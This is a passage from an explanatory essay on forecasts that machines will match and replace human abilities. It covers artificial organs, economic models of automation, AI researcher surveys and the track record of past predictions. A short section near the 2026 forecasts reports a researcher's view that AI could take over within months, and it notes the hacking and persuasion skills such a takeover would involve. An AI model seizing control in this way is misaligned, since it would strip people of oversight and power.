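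The immune system poses a further difficulty because nobody can list its tasks in advance. It has to recognize infections that don't exist yet, which it does by producing an enormous variety of cells and multiplying the ones that happen to fit the pathogen. It also has to avoid attacking the patient's own tissue anywhere in the body. The bionic man's spleen was meant to filter toxins from the blood, which is a small part of that work.

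These difficulties explain why engineers so often give up on building the chemistry themselves and use living cells instead. An artificial liver or immune system is still possible in principle, because living cells show that matter can perform these functions.

### Grown and transplanted organs

Experimental "bioartificial" kidneys combine a manufactured filter with living kidney cells. *Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine* describes other efforts to grow tissue in laboratories, or to alter animals' genes so that human patients can tolerate their organs. Donor hearts are scarce. Surgeons in the United States transplanted about 4,500 in 2024, while heart failure kills more than 450,000 Americans a year. Recipients have to take drugs that suppress the immune system, and Cohn estimated that about half die within ten years.

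Bernal would have called a laboratory-grown liver artificial, because people would have designed and assembled it. He might also have accepted a genetically altered pig's heart, though it mostly develops naturally in the pig. A donated human heart is not artificial by any sensible definition. If donated organs counted, the forecast would have been partly true before Moravec wrote it, because surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954.

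The distinction between manufactured parts and living tissue matters for the claim that machines can do what bodies do, though it hardly matters to a patient if the organ works. The fairest rule is to credit engineers only with the functions that their own components carry out. Under this rule, the filter in a bioartificial kidney would count as matching the kidney's filtering, but the living cells would not count as matching its chemistry. Under Bernal's broader definition, the whole device would count. The choice of rule could decide whether the forecast comes true for the liver, since living tissue may well provide the first good replacement.

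### Functions that a robot does not need

Whether a robot has a counterpart to digestion depends on how one describes the function. If digestion means supplying a body with energy, a charging socket does that. If it also means supplying material for growth and repair, the robot needs spare parts and someone to fit them. If it means turning bread into sugars, the robot has no counterpart. But a robot doesn't eat and has no use for one, so it can seem unfair to count the lack against the forecast.

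The broad description makes the forecast too easy to meet, because almost any machine has a power supply. It seems better to say that the robot doesn't need digestion. That is enough for Moravec's conclusion, but it doesn't help a woman whose intestines have failed. Feeding through a vein bypasses her digestion, much as the socket does for the robot, by supplying nutrients that a manufacturer has already broken down. However, her cells still need those nutrients, and bacteria can get in through the line.

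Other functions are only partly unnecessary. A robot can't catch influenza, though it needs protection from malicious software. It doesn't need a womb, but Moravec's robots would have to make more robots without human help, and today's robot factories still need people to run them.

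## From matching people to replacing them

People could stay in charge even if machines matched them at everything, or be pushed aside by machines that matched only half of what they do. Moravec therefore used a separate argument, based on competition, to get from matching to replacing. He argued that once machines can maintain human culture and reproduce without help, societies that hand the work to them will outgrow those that don't, so even people who would rather keep the work will come under pressure to give it up.

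### Robot companies and human pensioners

In his 1994 talk, Moravec described how robots might replace human workers. Robots first take over farming and manufacturing, and most people move into jobs amusing or serving one another. But service workers depend on customers who earn their money on farms and in factories, and the robots that replace those customers don't buy services. Money accumulates with the owners of the robot companies, and in the extreme case warehouses fill with goods that nobody else can afford. Moravec expected voters to end this by taxing the companies and paying everyone a pension, which governments could phase in by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

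By about 2050, he supposed, taxes would be the companies' biggest expense, and most of their income would come from human customers. Only people would ever have the vote. Designers would build corporate law into the machines' motives so that companies would not want to cheat, and law-abiding companies would unite against any that went rogue.

In this account people lose their jobs but keep considerable power, because as voters they decide what the companies may do, and as customers they decide which ones survive. Moravec expected unrestrained competition only in space, where companies would move partly to escape high taxes on Earth. There, stray company divisions and people who had turned themselves into robots would redesign themselves without limit, and any that fell behind would probably be eaten by their neighbors.

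The pensions are hard to reconcile with the argument that competition makes replacement inevitable. A company that replaces its workers to cut costs has the same reason to move wherever taxes are lowest, and countries that want its factories have a reason to lower their taxes. Moravec's pensioners are safe only if governments cooperate on taxes or the robots really have no wish to avoid them. But governments that could cooperate that well could also agree to keep some jobs for people. So either competition is too weak to make replacement inevitable, or it threatens the comfortable retirement he promised.

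### What competition selects for

People can lose a job before any machine matches them at it, because competition favors the cheapest way to get the job done, and that is often not a copy of the worker. Cars replaced horses without being able to do everything a horse can. A parcel company can likewise rearrange its shelves to suit simple robots instead of paying for mechanical hands as good as a packer's.

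Other human functions might never get a machine counterpart, because nobody would pay for one. Moravec's companies would sell robotic playmates and personalized art to humans, which would give them a reason to develop some abilities that a factory doesn't need. Much of that reason would disappear in space, far from human customers. Machines could displace people completely while lacking many human abilities, including essential ones, unless "essential" simply means whatever those machines need.

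### One hard task

Suppose the carer spends an hour each morning with the woman who has a sore hip, and machines learn to do everything except fifteen minutes of lifting and washing. Ignoring travel, one carer can now look after four times as many people, but no more, however good the machines become at conversation and diagnosis. A person still has to visit every house. Whether any carers lose their jobs depends on how many more families want visits at the lower price.

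Economists call a task like this a bottleneck. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo defines the word precisely for the whole economy. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. He suggests food, energy, science, logistics and national security as examples. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while its amount stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His examples include literature, hospitality, design and the work of judges, and he thinks academic economics may belong there too.

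Restrepo starts from two premises. One is that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, with the computers controlling machinery where the work is physical. The other is that the supply of computing grows without limit. For each kind of work he then writes, in effect:

work done = human labor + (computing used ÷ computing needed per unit of work)

Given enough computing, machines can make up for any shortage of people. Restrepo proves from this that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. People and machines won't permanently specialize in different bottleneck tasks, as trading countries do, because an essential task done only by people would become scarcer relative to everything else until it was worth automating. Supplementary work doesn't create that pressure, so people may keep doing some of it even though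 machines could. An AI therapist, for example, might be as good as the best human one but use more computing than the therapy is worth.

Wages in this economy can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing, so the share of income that goes to workers falls toward zero. Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work there as they used to. Restrepo concedes that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with machines for something else that is scarce, such as land or energy. The reasoning also applies only to total wages, so a worker whose last remaining task abruptly becomes automatable can still suffer a sudden pay cut.

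The fall toward zero might take a while to begin. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ FLOP a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Even on the lowest figure for the brain, the world's computers match only about a million people. Their capacity would have to grow about 8,000-fold to match 8 billion people, which would take about ten years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

Restrepo's conclusion is close to Moravec's, though Restrepo allows that many people might still have jobs. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes "we would not be missed". He also assumes that machines will be able to do all work, so the paper is about what would follow if the forecast came true and can't be evidence that it will.

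### A model with physical bottlenecks

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara, who teaches at ESADE Business School in Barcelona, adapts Restrepo's equations to make physical work much harder to automate than thought. Bara either lets some essential physical tasks require infinite computing or caps the supply of computing, and either change can keep people at work permanently. Computing requirements already differ from task to task in Restrepo's version, although Bara presents the adaptation as dropping an assumption that they are all the same.

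The claim that machines would need infinite resources to do some human tasks is hard to defend, because human bodies do those tasks with finite matter and energy. Robots have also made large gains in manual skill recently. A limit on computing power is more plausible, but it protects human work only if it is low enough.

Bara's numerical example uses finite costs and no ceiling. Output is the square root of cognitive work multiplied by physical work, so a hundredfold increase in cognitive work alone raises output only tenfold. He assumes that:

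- replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical
- people supply a billion hours of work a year, equal to about half a million full-time workers
- computers start with 10²² FLOP a year, and this grows by about 22 percent annually

Replacing a billion hours of cognitive work takes 10²³ FLOP a year, ten times the starting supply. Replacing a billion hours of physical work takes 10³⁰, a hundred million times the starting supply. The waiting times follow directly:

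- cognitive work: ln(10) ÷ 0.2 = 11.5 years
- physical work: ln(10⁸) ÷ 0.2 = 92.1 years

The eighty-year gap between them comes entirely from the assumption that physical work needs ten million times as much computing. The starting supply also looks like a mistake. In his introduction, Bara gives 10²² as the number of operations the world's AI computers can do per second, but in the example he uses the same number as the total for a year, which has over 30 million seconds. The table shows how his results change with the assumptions.

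| Assumptions | Years until cognitive work is automated | Years until physical work is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's own | 11.5 | 92.1 |
| Physical work needs a thousandth as much computing | 11.5 | 57.6 |
| Computing grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for sales of AI chips | 2.5 | 20.1 |
| The starting supply is 10²² FLOP per second | 0 | 5.8 |
| The same, with 3.5 billion full-time workers to replace | 0 | 50.0 |

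The zeros imply that computers can already do all cognitive work. This is false, which casts doubt on the whole exercise. The equations include only the amount of computing and assume that somebody knows how to use it. Bara offered the example as an illustration, so the figure of 92 years should not be quoted as a forecast. The general point about bottlenecks still holds, since people can keep a large share of income as long as machines can't do something essential.

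### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and her collaborators have surveyed AI researchers about dates three times. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2023 they added four publication venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Each person who answered a question about dates gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This table, based on their figures, shows when the average curve reached 10 and 50 percent.

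| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 percent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10 percent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50 percent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) originally gave 2059 for HLMI, and some sources use that date. The researchers later made small changes to their code and data cleaning, which moved the result to 2060.

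The 50 percent date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The extra publication venues don't seem to explain the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The 10 percent dates, however, were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, respondents from Asia still expected it sooner than the rest, by 11 years.

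The form of the question affects the forecast about as much as who answers it. The researchers asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. They asked the other half how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give compatible answers to both, but in 2023 the first wording produced a 50 percent date 17 years away and the second produced one 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight. Nobody knows which wording gets more accurate answers. The move toward earlier dates looks real, because even 34 years is less than the 37 that the combined answers gave in 2022.

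### Why full automation comes seventy years later

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI, although the two milestones look like nearly the same event. Some may have missed the instruction to consider only feasibility, as Sarma and colleagues did. If so, the gap would come from misreading the question rather than from forecasting slow adoption.

The respondents' examples count against the other explanation that Grace and colleagues suggested, that the word "occupations" made people think of physical work. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). People thinking mainly of physical work would presumably have named more manual jobs.

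Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to do every task within 45 years, but those asked about the job of AI researcher put its automation between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. Both forecasts can't be right, because AI researchers' work, most of which is done at a computer, is plainly among the tasks that human workers do. People seem to give much later dates when they picture a particular job.

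The order of the questions would strengthen that effect. People asked about full automation had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take even longer to automate, while people asked about HLMI went straight to the general question. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but few respondents probably expected a disruption long enough to delay full automation by seventy years.

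Framing is therefore the best explanation of the gap, though only an experiment that changed one feature of the questions at a time could show which feature is responsible. The later answer may still be more considered than 2047, because picturing a surgeon at work could remind people of difficulties they forget when they think about "every task".

Forecast dates are earlier when the target is easier. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 170 of the 549 experts they approached in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do most professions as well as a typical person by 2040. They also reproduce a much more pessimistic poll from a 2006 conference, whose question was closer to the mental half of Moravec's forecast. Asked when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent of the 123 people who answered chose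 "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never".

### Forecasts from 2026

Newer forecasts mostly leave out physical work. The forecasting company FutureSearch compares forecasters' predictions of when machines will be able to do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). It asked about a system that would outdo a top professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

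The experts' 50 percent chance by 2050 assumes that the system arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80 percent, so their overall chance for 2050 is 40 percent. They also gave 2065 as the date by which the conditional chance reaches 75 percent, and a straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50 percent in about 2057. That is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, which covers physical work too. The two groups contain different people and answered different questions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat "the experts" as having one view.

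The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much earlier and narrower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) considers when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters' favorite method is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, making them five times as fast. The forecasters work out how long each doubling takes and extend the trend until the speedup is large enough.

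Three months later they had new evidence about research as a whole. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

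The evidence is less solid than the date suggests. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the low end AI would have contributed very little. The definition also compares AI working alone with people working alone, so a company that preferred the AI might still keep its human researchers if the two did better together.

Other forecasters also changed their minds after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, but also notes many skeptics. A takeover would be another way for machines to displace people without matching most of what they do, since it would require skills like hacking and persuasion but not cooking or nursing.

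None of these forecasts covers whether machines will feel anything. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about this in *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median estimate was a 50 percent chance that a computer system capable of subjective experience would exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider such systems likely or important.

| Forecast | Date | What it leaves out |
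|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | 2047 | Unpaid activities, bodily functions, roles that favor humans as such |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | 2116 | The same |
| Most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 2040 | The remaining professions, unpaid activities, bodily functions |
| Non-physical occupations (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if before 2100 | Physical work, a tenth of non-physical tasks, unpaid activities, bodily functions |
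| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | Everything except AI research |
| Subjective experience (Caviola and Saad) | 2050 | All practical abilities |

Superhuman AI researchers could bring the other dates forward by designing better robots and artificial organs, but how far depends on the bottlenecks in that work. They might design a new artificial heart in an afternoon, but surgeons would still have to implant it, and a trial of five-year survival would still take five years.

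## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many of the dates earlier forecasters chose have passed, so we can check how well they did. One of the first systematic attempts began in 1963 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that advised the armed forces. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts about the next fifty years. Their questions covered machine translation, artificial organs, household robots and machines that could pass intelligence tests.

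### RAND's six panels

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds so that experts can see the group's answers and reasons and revise their own. The experts answered in writing rather than face to face, so an eloquent or famous member could not sway the rest. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied at least once. Half of those who replied worked or consulted for RAND. The others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

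Six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons, each received four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel's answers to the first produced a list of 49 inventions that it thought the world needed and could have within fifty years. In the second, each member estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each member gave each invention an even chance of arriving. In the last two rounds, they asked members whose dates were unusual for their reasons, and passed some of these on to the rest of the panel.

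The table scores nine of the developments. Gordon and Helmer printed some median dates as numbers and showed the others on charts, in order of date. Where the table gives a range, the median falls between two numbered dates on the same chart.

| Development | Median date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New organs from transplants or artificial parts | 1971–1975 | Met: surgeons were transplanting kidneys regularly |
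| Automatic translation | 1971–1975 | Thirty to forty years late |
| Implanted organs of plastic and electronic parts | 1975–1983 | Partly met: pacemakers were common, but artificial hearts were experimental |
| Electronic prostheses, such as radar for the blind and motorized limbs | 1979–1990 | Met in crude form |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Met in narrow fields; general programs came in the 2020s |
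| Widespread robot services, including household robots | 1979–1990 | Not yet met, apart from simple machines such as robot vacuums |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Probably met in the mid-2020s, about 35 years late |
| Chemicals that make new organs and limbs grow | 2000–2020 | Not yet met |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | Not yet met |

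The successful forecasts owe a lot to wording that was easy to satisfy. Surgeons had transplanted a kidney ten years before the study, and any motorized arm, however clumsy, counts as an electronic prosthesis. When Gordon and Helmer summarized the results as a picture of 1984, they went further, saying that implanting artificial organs would be "common practice". That was true of pacemakers but not of hearts. The first patient to receive a permanent artificial heart, in 1982, lived for 112 days.

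Whether the brain-link forecast came true depends just as much on its wording. Cathy Hutchinson's electrodes let her steer a robot arm in 2011, a year after the date the automation panel had forecast. But the electrodes restored an ability she had lost, while the panel had in mind a link that would let people think better than anyone can unaided.

The experts allowed for being a few years out. For something they expected in 2000, the middle half of their dates typically ran from 1988 to 2024. The panels also gave the years by which they were 90 percent confident, which were typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds years. At that ratio, a development with an even chance by 1990, 26 years after the study, would be 90 percent likely by about 2011 (1964 + 1.8 × 26). Household robots and the high-IQ machine missed that date too. A translator with an even chance by 1973 would have been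 90 percent likely by 1980. The panels were therefore too confident as well as too early, although the misses aren't fully independent, because translation, diagnosis and housework all needed software that nobody knew how to write.

### Agreement and accuracy

Repeated rounds brought the experts' answers closer together. On the questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. This narrowing does not by itself show that the answers became more accurate.

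The question about IQ tests was originally about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a question about when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range of the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. The panel now agreed fairly closely, partly because the question had become easier and clearer, but even the late end of its range was about 25 years too early.

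Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous and that not every panelist was an expert on every item. One respondent complained that a single expert's opinion was worth more on its own than when combined with many people's guesses.

Helmer was less cautious three years later. In *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), he called it "virtually certain" that by 2000 machines would translate between languages and surgeons would commonly replace worn-out organs with artificial ones, extending many people's lives. He was equally sure of a permanent colony on the Moon. He thought it very probable that highly intelligent machines would work alongside scientists and engineers, and he gave the brain link a good chance. Machines that work alongside scientists did arrive, but about 25 years later than he forecast.

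He was optimistic partly because the cost of electronic computer components had fallen 100,000-fold in twenty years, and he expected the world's computing power to go on doubling every year for the next decade. Costs kept falling, but this didn't produce a program that could translate. In 1966 a committee advising the US government had reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

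Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, wrote for RAND that many of the 1964 predictions had come true, and gave artificial organs and automated translators as examples. This is right if timing is ignored, but it is far too generous for dated forecasts, since it counts a prediction about the early 1970s as correct because of software that people were using in 2020.

Bauman also points out that the population panel made a large error in the other direction. Its median forecast was about 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The study's experts therefore expected machines to improve much faster than they did and the population to grow much more slowly.

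At least one other early Delphi study had similar trouble. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 forecast to judge it with hindsight. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Simon's twenty years

In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". His forecast was about as broad as Moravec's but had a much earlier deadline. It resembles the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), except that Simon did not require the machines to be cheaper than people.

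The deadline for Simon's forecast passed in 1985, when machines could not do most of the work in an ordinary office or kitchen. Forty-one years later, the forecast is still false. Computers can do a large share of the mental work he had in mind, but no robot can replace a plumber or a carer who lifts a woman with a sore hip.

Simon knew the field well. He and Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. In the late 1950s they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years after that deadline. It is harder to say when the second prediction came true, because mathematicians used computers in important proofs long before computers contributed ideas, but by 2026 it clearly had.

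Simon took early success at logic as a sign that the rest would soon follow, an example of what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. But Dreyfus's own guess, that computers might be near their limits, was less accurate in the long run. Simon was right that machines would master chess and mathematics, but wrong to think that they would do it in a decade or two and that the rest of human work would take hardly any longer.

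### Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is unusually easy to check because it has chapters on life in 2009 and 2019, each containing many separate predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total.

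Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. He published the results in 2013, and the verdicts split fairly evenly between true and false. The large difference between these verdicts and the forecaster's own comes mostly from how strictly a judge reads words like "most", "routinely" and "common", since anyone could see in 2010 what telephones and cars could do. A forecaster grading his own work has an obvious reason to read such words loosely.

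The predictions in the 2019 chapter were much less accurate. Armstrong took 105 statements from it and recruited 34 assessors, who rated 12 percent true and 52 percent false. The other 36 percent fell in between or could not be decided. Some decline was likely, because Kurzweil was looking twenty years ahead instead of ten. He also tended to predict that new machines would be everywhere by the target date, and a machine can work well for years before most people own one.

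Several of the predictions that missed their dates have since come true. Kurzweil expected people to commonly use telephones that translated conversations in 2009, and phone apps could do this a decade later. He expected that in 2019 people would be starting relationships with simulated personalities, as companions and teachers, and artists would face serious competition from programs in every art. It was hard to call either prediction correct in 2019. By 2026 many people confided in chatbots, and programs were producing pictures, songs and stories that audiences often could not tell from human work.

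Seven years after the deadline, his predictions about machines' mental abilities look roughly right, but his predictions about physical machines have aged less well. In the 2019 chapter, nearly every home has reliable household robots, and people with paralyzed legs routinely climb stairs using robotic supports and nerve stimulation. Automatic systems do all the driving on highways, where people are no longer allowed to drive. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, and a few patients walk with robotic supports, but none of this is routine in the way he described.

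### A finding that rested on a spreadsheet error

One forecaster's record may just reflect that person's temperament. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a general pattern by comparing 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them soon.

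Other writers most often repeated the finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This seemed to show that working on AI did not help people predict when it would arrive.

AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace helped found, later discovered that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column recording whether each person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column recording how each person arrived at their prediction, where the possible entries included an appeal to expert or non-expert authority. A journalist who quoted a professor could therefore count as an expert, while a professor who gave an argument might not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

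When AI Impacts sorted the same people by occupation, it did find that researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. That could mean that they knew more, or that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose a career in building it.

The correction removes a reason to think experts ignorant, but it doesn't show that their predictions are accurate. Even if experts and non-experts had given identical dates, both groups might have been right. Only outcomes can test the predictions. Most predictions whose deadlines had passed by 2012 had failed. The cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on the misread column, and it includes Simon's twenty years and Kurzweil's "quarter of a century".

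### Forecasts that were too slow

In the past two years, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with eighteen months of results. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, includes his own errors. The table gives some of the comparisons.

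| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
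| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error is in the last row, where the date AI researchers gave in December 2024 was 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

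According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. This counts against dismissing such promises as marketing, though the result covers an unusually good period for the people who made them.

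Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. Progress has been steady on a scale where doubling a score from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as doubling it from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, expecting only two more points in the next six underestimates the trend. From a score of 10, the same mistake gives a forecast of 12 when the trend implies 20.

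The first mistake resembles the one behind the late median in Cotra's model, which assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did. It also connects the six failures in the table, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. RAND's experts were similarly too early on several kinds of software at once.

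Some recent forecasts have still overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By July their preliminary estimate had risen to 75 percent. Revenue, however, was higher than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

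Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which was too optimistic if anything. He was right that AI would not have had large effects on employment or economic output by now. RAND's automation panel had wrongly expected large effects on employment, with a median date between 1974 and 1979 for automation to displace a quarter of the workforce from offices and services.

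### Minds, robots and organs

For decades, forecasts about mental abilities predicted dates that were too early, and then, quite suddenly, the predicted dates were too late. Machine translation and chess arrived thirty or forty years after the first dates that forecasters confidently gave. By December 2024, AI researchers were predicting that a famous mathematical result was three decades away, when it was less than two years away. The long record of disappointment may have taught forecasters that AI always takes longer than people say, just as that stopped being true.

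When forecasts about robots have been wrong so far, they have always been too early. RAND's panel expected widespread robot services by 1990 at the latest, Moravec expected a general-purpose robot by 2010, and Kurzweil expected reliable household robots by 2019. No robot on sale today would satisfy any of these forecasts. Robots' recent gains on tests suggest that progress could start to outpace forecasts, as it did for mental work.

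With artificial organs, by contrast, the first devices often appeared close to the predicted dates but took far longer than expected to become good or common. An artificial heart kept a patient alive in 1982, within the period RAND's science panel had predicted, yet more than forty years later most recipients still use one only while they wait for a transplant. The prediction could count as a success if judged by the first operation, but not if judged by whether patients can go home with a permanent heart.

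Another set of old forecasts shows a similar divide. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, using a method that Coefficient Giving considers reasonable. His judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. The successes included pocket telephones, which engineers could build by making known components smaller and cheaper. Machine translation and household robots also depended on computers, but they needed more than smaller components.

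No single correction will fix a forecast that covers everything people do. The AI researchers' date of 2047 for HLMI covers both proving theorems and folding trousers, and it depends on the slowest task because HLMI requires machines to do them all. Experience since 2024 gives reason to expect machines to do the mental tasks sooner. But any date for the physical tasks should be treated warily, because in sixty years of promises about household robots, forecasters have so far never been too pessimistic about when a robot would do the housework.

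## Are such forecasts speculative or unfalsifiable?

Some critics of forecasts like Moravec's say that nothing could show them to be false, some that they go far beyond the evidence, and some that people believe them as others believe a religion. One of these complaints can apply to a forecast without the others. For example, the forecast that a robot will win Wimbledon next summer would be easy to refute, but there is no evidence for it.

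### "Some day", "by 2040" and "never"

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. Whether a forecast about machines is falsifiable depends largely on its time frame.

| Claim | What would prove it true | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Some day a machine will do this | One machine that does it | Nothing, however long people wait |
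| A machine will do this by the end of 2040 | One machine that does it by then | No such machine by then |
| No machine will ever do this | Nothing, however long people wait | One machine that does it |

Predicting that machines will "never" do something is riskier than predicting that they will "some day", because a single machine can refute a "never". Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than an airliner that held ten people. Scornful dismissals are nearly as risky. In July 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called this "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find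 proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, reported OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

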